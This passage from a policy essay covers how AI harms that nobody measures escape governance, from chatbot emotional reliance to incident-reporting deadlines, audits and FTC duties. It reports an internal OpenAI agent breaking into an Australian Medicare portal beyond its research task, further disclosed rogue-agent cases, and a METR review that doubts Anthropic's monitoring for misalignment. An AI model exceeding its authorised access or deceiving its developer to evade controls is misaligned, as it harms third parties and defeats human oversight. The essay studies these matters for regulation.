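OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests, and it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies for future models. The additions give it a better chance of catching a model like the April 2025 version before release. However, OpenAI did not announce a score that would stop a launch, although it has done so for cyberattacks.

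### Loneliness that leaves no trace in the messages

OpenAI's figures are also weekly, which makes it hard to see dependence that develops slowly. If 1.2 million people show signs of emotional attachment each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are always the same people, to 62.4 million, if they are different people every week. The first case suggests lasting dependence and the second a brief phase that many people go through. Readers could tell these cases apart only if OpenAI followed the same users over time and published the results.

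Some people may become lonelier without writing anything that looks like distress or attachment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

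Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also reported more contact with others in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day.

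Two weeks after the experiment, those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, although only 442 people answered that survey. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have affected their answers. All of them had agreed to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week, which heavy users who depend on it might refuse. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader psychological well-being. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a survey. If the finding is correct, software that searches messages for signs of emotional attachment would miss most of the people affected, since they were asking for things like practical guidance and information.

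Gallup, a polling company, and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab studied the use of AI for company in a much larger survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. But the researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

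The researchers used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). The 33% is therefore a rough guide to how common AI companionship is among young people. The study also found that feeling safe at home, household finances and the relationship with a caregiver had stronger links with well-being than online habits did. A regulator who saw only the figure for AI and loneliness could easily blame chatbots too much.

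### Did the missing metric delay action?

OpenAI's own account is the best evidence that the missing metric mattered. Its testers sensed a problem but had no number to support them, and the company gave more weight to the metrics it had. The previous GPT-5 model's scores support the same conclusion. It did best on suicide, which had long been in OpenAI's standard tests, and far worse on the two subjects that had not. The three tests may differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if developers improve what they routinely test.

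The legal response, however, contradicts the strong version of the claim that metrics determine which harms get governed. California imposed duties and gave people a right to sue before OpenAI published any estimate, and the Raines sued without one. An earlier estimate of a million people a week might have led to a faster or stricter law. But SB 243 went from proposal to signature in less than nine months, so the lack of an estimate is unlikely to have caused a long delay once legislators had taken up the issue.

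Public pressure may also have produced the metric, but this is less certain. OpenAI published its estimates two months after the lawsuit and six weeks after the FTC asked how it measured harm, so the timing fits. However, the company was already researching emotional reliance before either event, and in May it had promised better tests because of its own failed update. The lawsuit and the inquiry probably gave it a stronger reason to publish numbers that it might otherwise have kept private.

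This is also an easy case for the political view, because a family can identify a death, collect the messages that came before it and tell a legislature about it. Nobody could do the same with a fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness. No single user could show that ChatGPT had made them lonelier, and without experiments like Zhao and colleagues' they might never suspect it. SB 243 offers such people little beyond break reminders, which companies must give only to users they know are minors.

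## Ways to bring unmeasured harms into view

A company that doesn't test whether its chatbot makes people lonelier has no results to report on loneliness. Governments can look for harms missing from company reports by requiring companies to report on more measures or to state what they don't measure. They can also require reports after accidents, send in auditors, or enforce general duties that don't depend on a metric.

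### Adding to the list

The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets anyone petition EPA to add a chemical. The agency then has 180 days to start writing a rule or explain its refusal. If a state governor files the petition and EPA does neither, the chemical is added to the list. Petitions work only if somebody already suspects a chemical and can gather evidence that it is harmful.

In December 2019, Congress passed a law that put some PFAS on the list immediately and named several events that automatically add others without a petition, according to EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI*. Of the 17 PFAS added automatically for the reporting years 2024 to 2026, 15 were added because EPA had finalised a toxicity value, an official estimate of how harmful a chemical is at a given exposure. The other two met the criteria earlier but stayed off the list while their identities were confidential.

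Sodium perfluorohexanesulfonate, for example, joined the list on 1 January 2026 after EPA finished its toxicity assessment in 2025, and factories must send their first reports by July 2027. EPA's *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2026) states that the agency has "no discretion" over such additions. But EPA has some control over which toxicity values it finishes, and a chemical that nobody has studied won't get one, so the automatic route still favours harms that somebody has measured.

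The Toxics Release Inventory now lists 206 PFAS, according to WaterWorld's *EPA adds PFHxS-Na to toxics release inventory, expanding PFAS reporting*, but factories have filed few reports on them. EPA could get more by lowering the 100-pound reporting threshold. In December 2024 it decided that it had received too few reports to justify a change, though it acknowledged that continued limited reporting might mean the threshold was too high. EPA did remove an exemption that had let factories ignore PFAS at low concentrations, which should increase reporting.

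An agency can also shrink a reporting system. In September 2025, EPA proposed ending most of its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which it called burdensome (EPA, 2025). Under the proposal, 46 categories of emitters and suppliers would stop reporting (EPA fact sheet, 2026). Only the oil and gas category would remain, and most of that industry would not have to report again until 2034, according to *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

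On 27 February 2026, the day it published the PFAS addition, EPA moved the deadline for 2025 greenhouse gas reports from 31 March to 30 October. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that about 8,200 large emitters were covered and that the agency expected to finish the repeal by October. EPA does not appear to have published a final repeal by early December.

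The two lists probably fared differently because of who controlled them. Congress had ordered the PFAS additions, whereas EPA believed it could drop most greenhouse gas reporting and still meet its legal obligations. The exception for oil and gas fits this explanation, since Congress has scheduled a charge on the industry's methane, starting with 2034 emissions. Companies also sometimes want to keep such systems. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken methane reporting but save the federal system, which it relies on.

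AI laws could copy the automatic trigger. For example, a harm might join the EU's mandatory list once regulators confirmed 20 serious cases in a year. Emotional reliance on chatbots could then qualify before anyone had a good test for it. If the trigger were a validated test instead, the law would have the same weakness as the PFAS rule.

### Writing down what nobody measures

A less demanding remedy is to have companies explain in writing why they left a risk unmeasured. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework, a company identifies the risks of its system and then chooses how to measure them. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the actions that NIST suggests under an item called MEASURE 1.1. These include documenting any identified risk that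 the company will not measure, justifying that decision, and recording metrics that the company considered but did not use.

Under MEASURE 1.1, a company about to release a chatbot might record that its staff had identified emotional reliance as a risk, considered counting hours of use, and rejected that count because long use can be harmless. The record could also name the person responsible for finding a better measure and set a date. An executive who approved the release would then at least have seen that the risk was unmeasured. Such a record should also include gaps like the one before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy but had no test for it.

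There is little sign that developers publish these records. Reuel and colleagues found no release report in which a company said it had skipped a test. Companies may keep such records privately, since the framework doesn't require them to publish anything. OpenAI has come close to publishing such a record in its safety frameworks, where it explained why it stopped tracking nuclear weapons and admitted that it had no tiers for manipulation.

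Companies may avoid the practice because a signed note that they knew of a danger and chose not to test for it could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. A law could make the record compulsory, so that a careful company was not the only one taking that risk. Even then, the record would cover only harms the company had thought of. NIST's suggestions for risks that current methods can't measure would partly address this, since they include ways for users to challenge faulty results and for affected communities to take part.

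### Reports after something goes wrong

Incident reporting can catch harms that nobody predicted, because an event triggers the report. The law still has to define the event and when the reporting period starts.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident qualify:

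- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

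In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending, provided a difficult test of these rules. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

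OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address that receives security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

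If 12 August is the date of discovery, OpenAI took 29 days to send the email. The deadlines in the three sets of rules would have been much earlier:

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, because it takes effect in 2027 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Possibly |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |

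SB 53 probably wouldn't have applied because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. Its fourth kind of incident requires a model to deceive its own developer, but Information Age describes an attack on someone else's server. The EU's five-day reporting deadline fits the event better, if the breach was serious enough and the rules covered this internal agent. But the EU's reports go to European authorities and California's go to a Californian office, so none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

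The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August. To shorten that gap, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents or review the logs within a set time. OpenAI found this breach only because it went back through old runs, and a company that had not done so would have had nothing to report.

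Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review of AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. This is much broader than California's reporting rule because it doesn't depend on death, injury or catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the plans also include a new regulator and independent checks of the most advanced models. Legislation is due in 2027. The government acted before it had any measure of how common the problem was, as California did with SB 243.

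### Why incident counts need a denominator

A count of incident reports can easily mislead. Suppose a company reports that its agents caused 10 serious incidents in 1 million tasks one year and 20 in 4 million the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 10 to 5 per million. If the company noticed only half of its incidents in the first year and all of them in the second, the true rate has fallen from 20 to 5 per million. The public still faces twice as many reported incidents, so a regulator needs both the count and the rate.

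In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance is how to count the opportunities for harm, or the denominator. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. There is no agreed unit for deepfakes, which could be counted by the number of fake files or the number of people who see them.

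The choice of denominator can make the same harm look common or extremely rare. Santoro describes three candidates for AI in hospitals. Here is how they would work in a hypothetical hospital where 10 patients come to harm:

| Denominator | Number | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from AI models | 600,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Clinical decisions made with AI advice | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Patient stays in which AI was active | 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

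The first makes the hospital look safest, but most of those outputs are generated in the background and no doctor acts on them. Santoro thinks hospitals could count the second with better record-keeping. None of the three rates would show that AI caused the harm. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors didn't use AI. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, since one overall rate could hide a much higher rate for some patients.

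The rate of agent misbehavior also depends on which runs are counted. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If all 19 had come from 2 billion runs, the rate would be about one in 105 million. But if only 200,000 of those runs had internet access, the rate among runs that could have attacked an outside website would be about one in 10,500. A useful reporting law would therefore require companies to report how many runs they reviewed and how many of those had the access needed to do harm.

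### What an auditor can confirm

Auditors can examine internal logs and other evidence that outsiders never see, without waiting for an accident. How much the annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 uncover will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company that leaves discrimination out of its framework could pass every year without testing for it.

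METR published a more searching review in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

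That difference matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, that conclusion may not hold when the company releases a stronger one, whereas good safeguards might have carried over to the new model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

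METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with the extra material, METR could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous tendencies, because no existing test would settle the question.

The review also covered a risk that was already on Anthropic's list. An annual audit would find more missing harms if the auditor had to ask users, data workers and other affected people what the company didn't track. These interviews would cost more than checking documents, and the auditor would need protection from a client that disliked the findings.

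### Duties that need no metric

Regulators can also act under general laws. American law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the FTC doesn't need a list of AI dangers or a training compute threshold to enforce it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. Unlike the FTC's 2025 inquiry into chatbots, which was a general study, this investigation could lead to enforcement.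 Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

This approach can reach harms that SB 53 misses. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980) accepts that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. The hypothetical tax advice that cost 20 million people $100 each could therefore qualify. But the statement also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a slight rise in loneliness would be much harder to pursue.

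Enforcing a general duty also requires evidence. The FTC would have to show that the bad advice caused the losses, and it would probably need the company's records to do so. It usually acts after people have been hurt, chooses its cases, and changes priorities with its leadership. It also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair practices. The rule against deception is easiest to apply when a company has made a false claim, which gives companies another reason to say little about their safeguards.

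Australia is considering a different general duty. Bot Mutiny reports that the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Some countries already have such an offence for bribery, which makes a company liable for bribery by its staff unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar offence for AI agents would give companies a reason to look for dangers that aren't listed on any form. But courts would have to decide which procedures are adequate, and a small developer might find that uncertainty harder to manage than a clear rule.

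### The cost of asking for more

Companies often object to the cost of reporting. EPA claimed that ending most greenhouse gas reporting would save up to $2.4 billion, or about $290,000 for each of the 8,200 emitters. Beveridge & Diamond describe the saving as annual. If it were the total for ten years, each emitter would save about $29,000 a year, and the argument for repeal would be much weaker. AI developers are fewer and often richer than these emitters, so the cost of a few extra disclosures should rarely be the deciding factor for the largest of them.

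The better objection to requiring more reports is that regulators have limited attention. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for a day and a half when few people were sending such reports. Suppose a regulator can investigate 50 reports a month. If it receives 40, of which five are serious, it can investigate all five. If a broader law brings in 1,000 reports a month, of which ten are serious, and staff pick 50 at random, they will find one serious case every two months on average, 90% fewer than before, even though twice as many serious cases are reported.

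Sorting reports by severity would avoid much of this, but someone would again have to decide in advance which harms are serious. A regulator could investigate every report in the highest severity grade and a random sample of the rest. If the same unexpected harm kept appearing in the sample, the regulator would have reason to change the grades.

More metrics can also dilute attention inside a company, as the multitask model predicts when different kinds of work compete for the same staff. This objection is strongest for permanent metrics that staff must calculate for every AI model. It is weaker for a short list of unmeasured risks, which takes little work to write, and for incident reports, which a company files only when something happens.

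### Reviewing the measurements

Regulators could also retire metrics that no longer work, which would make room for new ones. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, propose that oversight bodies regularly check whether each metric still tracks what its designers wanted to measure. They suggest four warning signs:

- scores suddenly approach the maximum
- the best systems become hard to tell apart
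- scores improve but results in the real world don't
- test questions turn up in training data

The proposal includes independent reviewers, and several evaluators with different incentives so that no single interest controls the result. It would also give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so a benchmark would lose its validity unless somebody showed that it still worked. ExploitBench would have been an obvious candidate for review after Astra's perfect score. OpenAI replaced the benchmark voluntarily, but the proposal would have required it to do so.

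Gasser and his co-authors want reviewers to go beyond replacing old tests and ask why a metric failed and whether the assumptions behind it were wrong. They give the example of a platform that rewards its AI for user engagement and so ends up promoting divisive content, a problem that a better engagement score wouldn't fix. They propose that engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet periodically to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Of all their suggestions, these meetings are the most likely to uncover a harm that has no metric, because people outside the company can raise it.

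It is also the hardest to enforce, because a company could hold the meeting and change nothing. A regulator would need the power to demand a written response and check what the company did afterwards.

Sunset clauses can also make it easier to end reporting altogether. The EPA has had to propose a rule, take comments and postpone a deadline in its attempt to end greenhouse gas reporting. With a sunset clause, the agency might have ended the programme just by failing to renew it. A safer version would let a benchmark expire but keep the duty to report on the danger, so that a company whose test had stopped working would have to find another or explain publicly why it couldn't.
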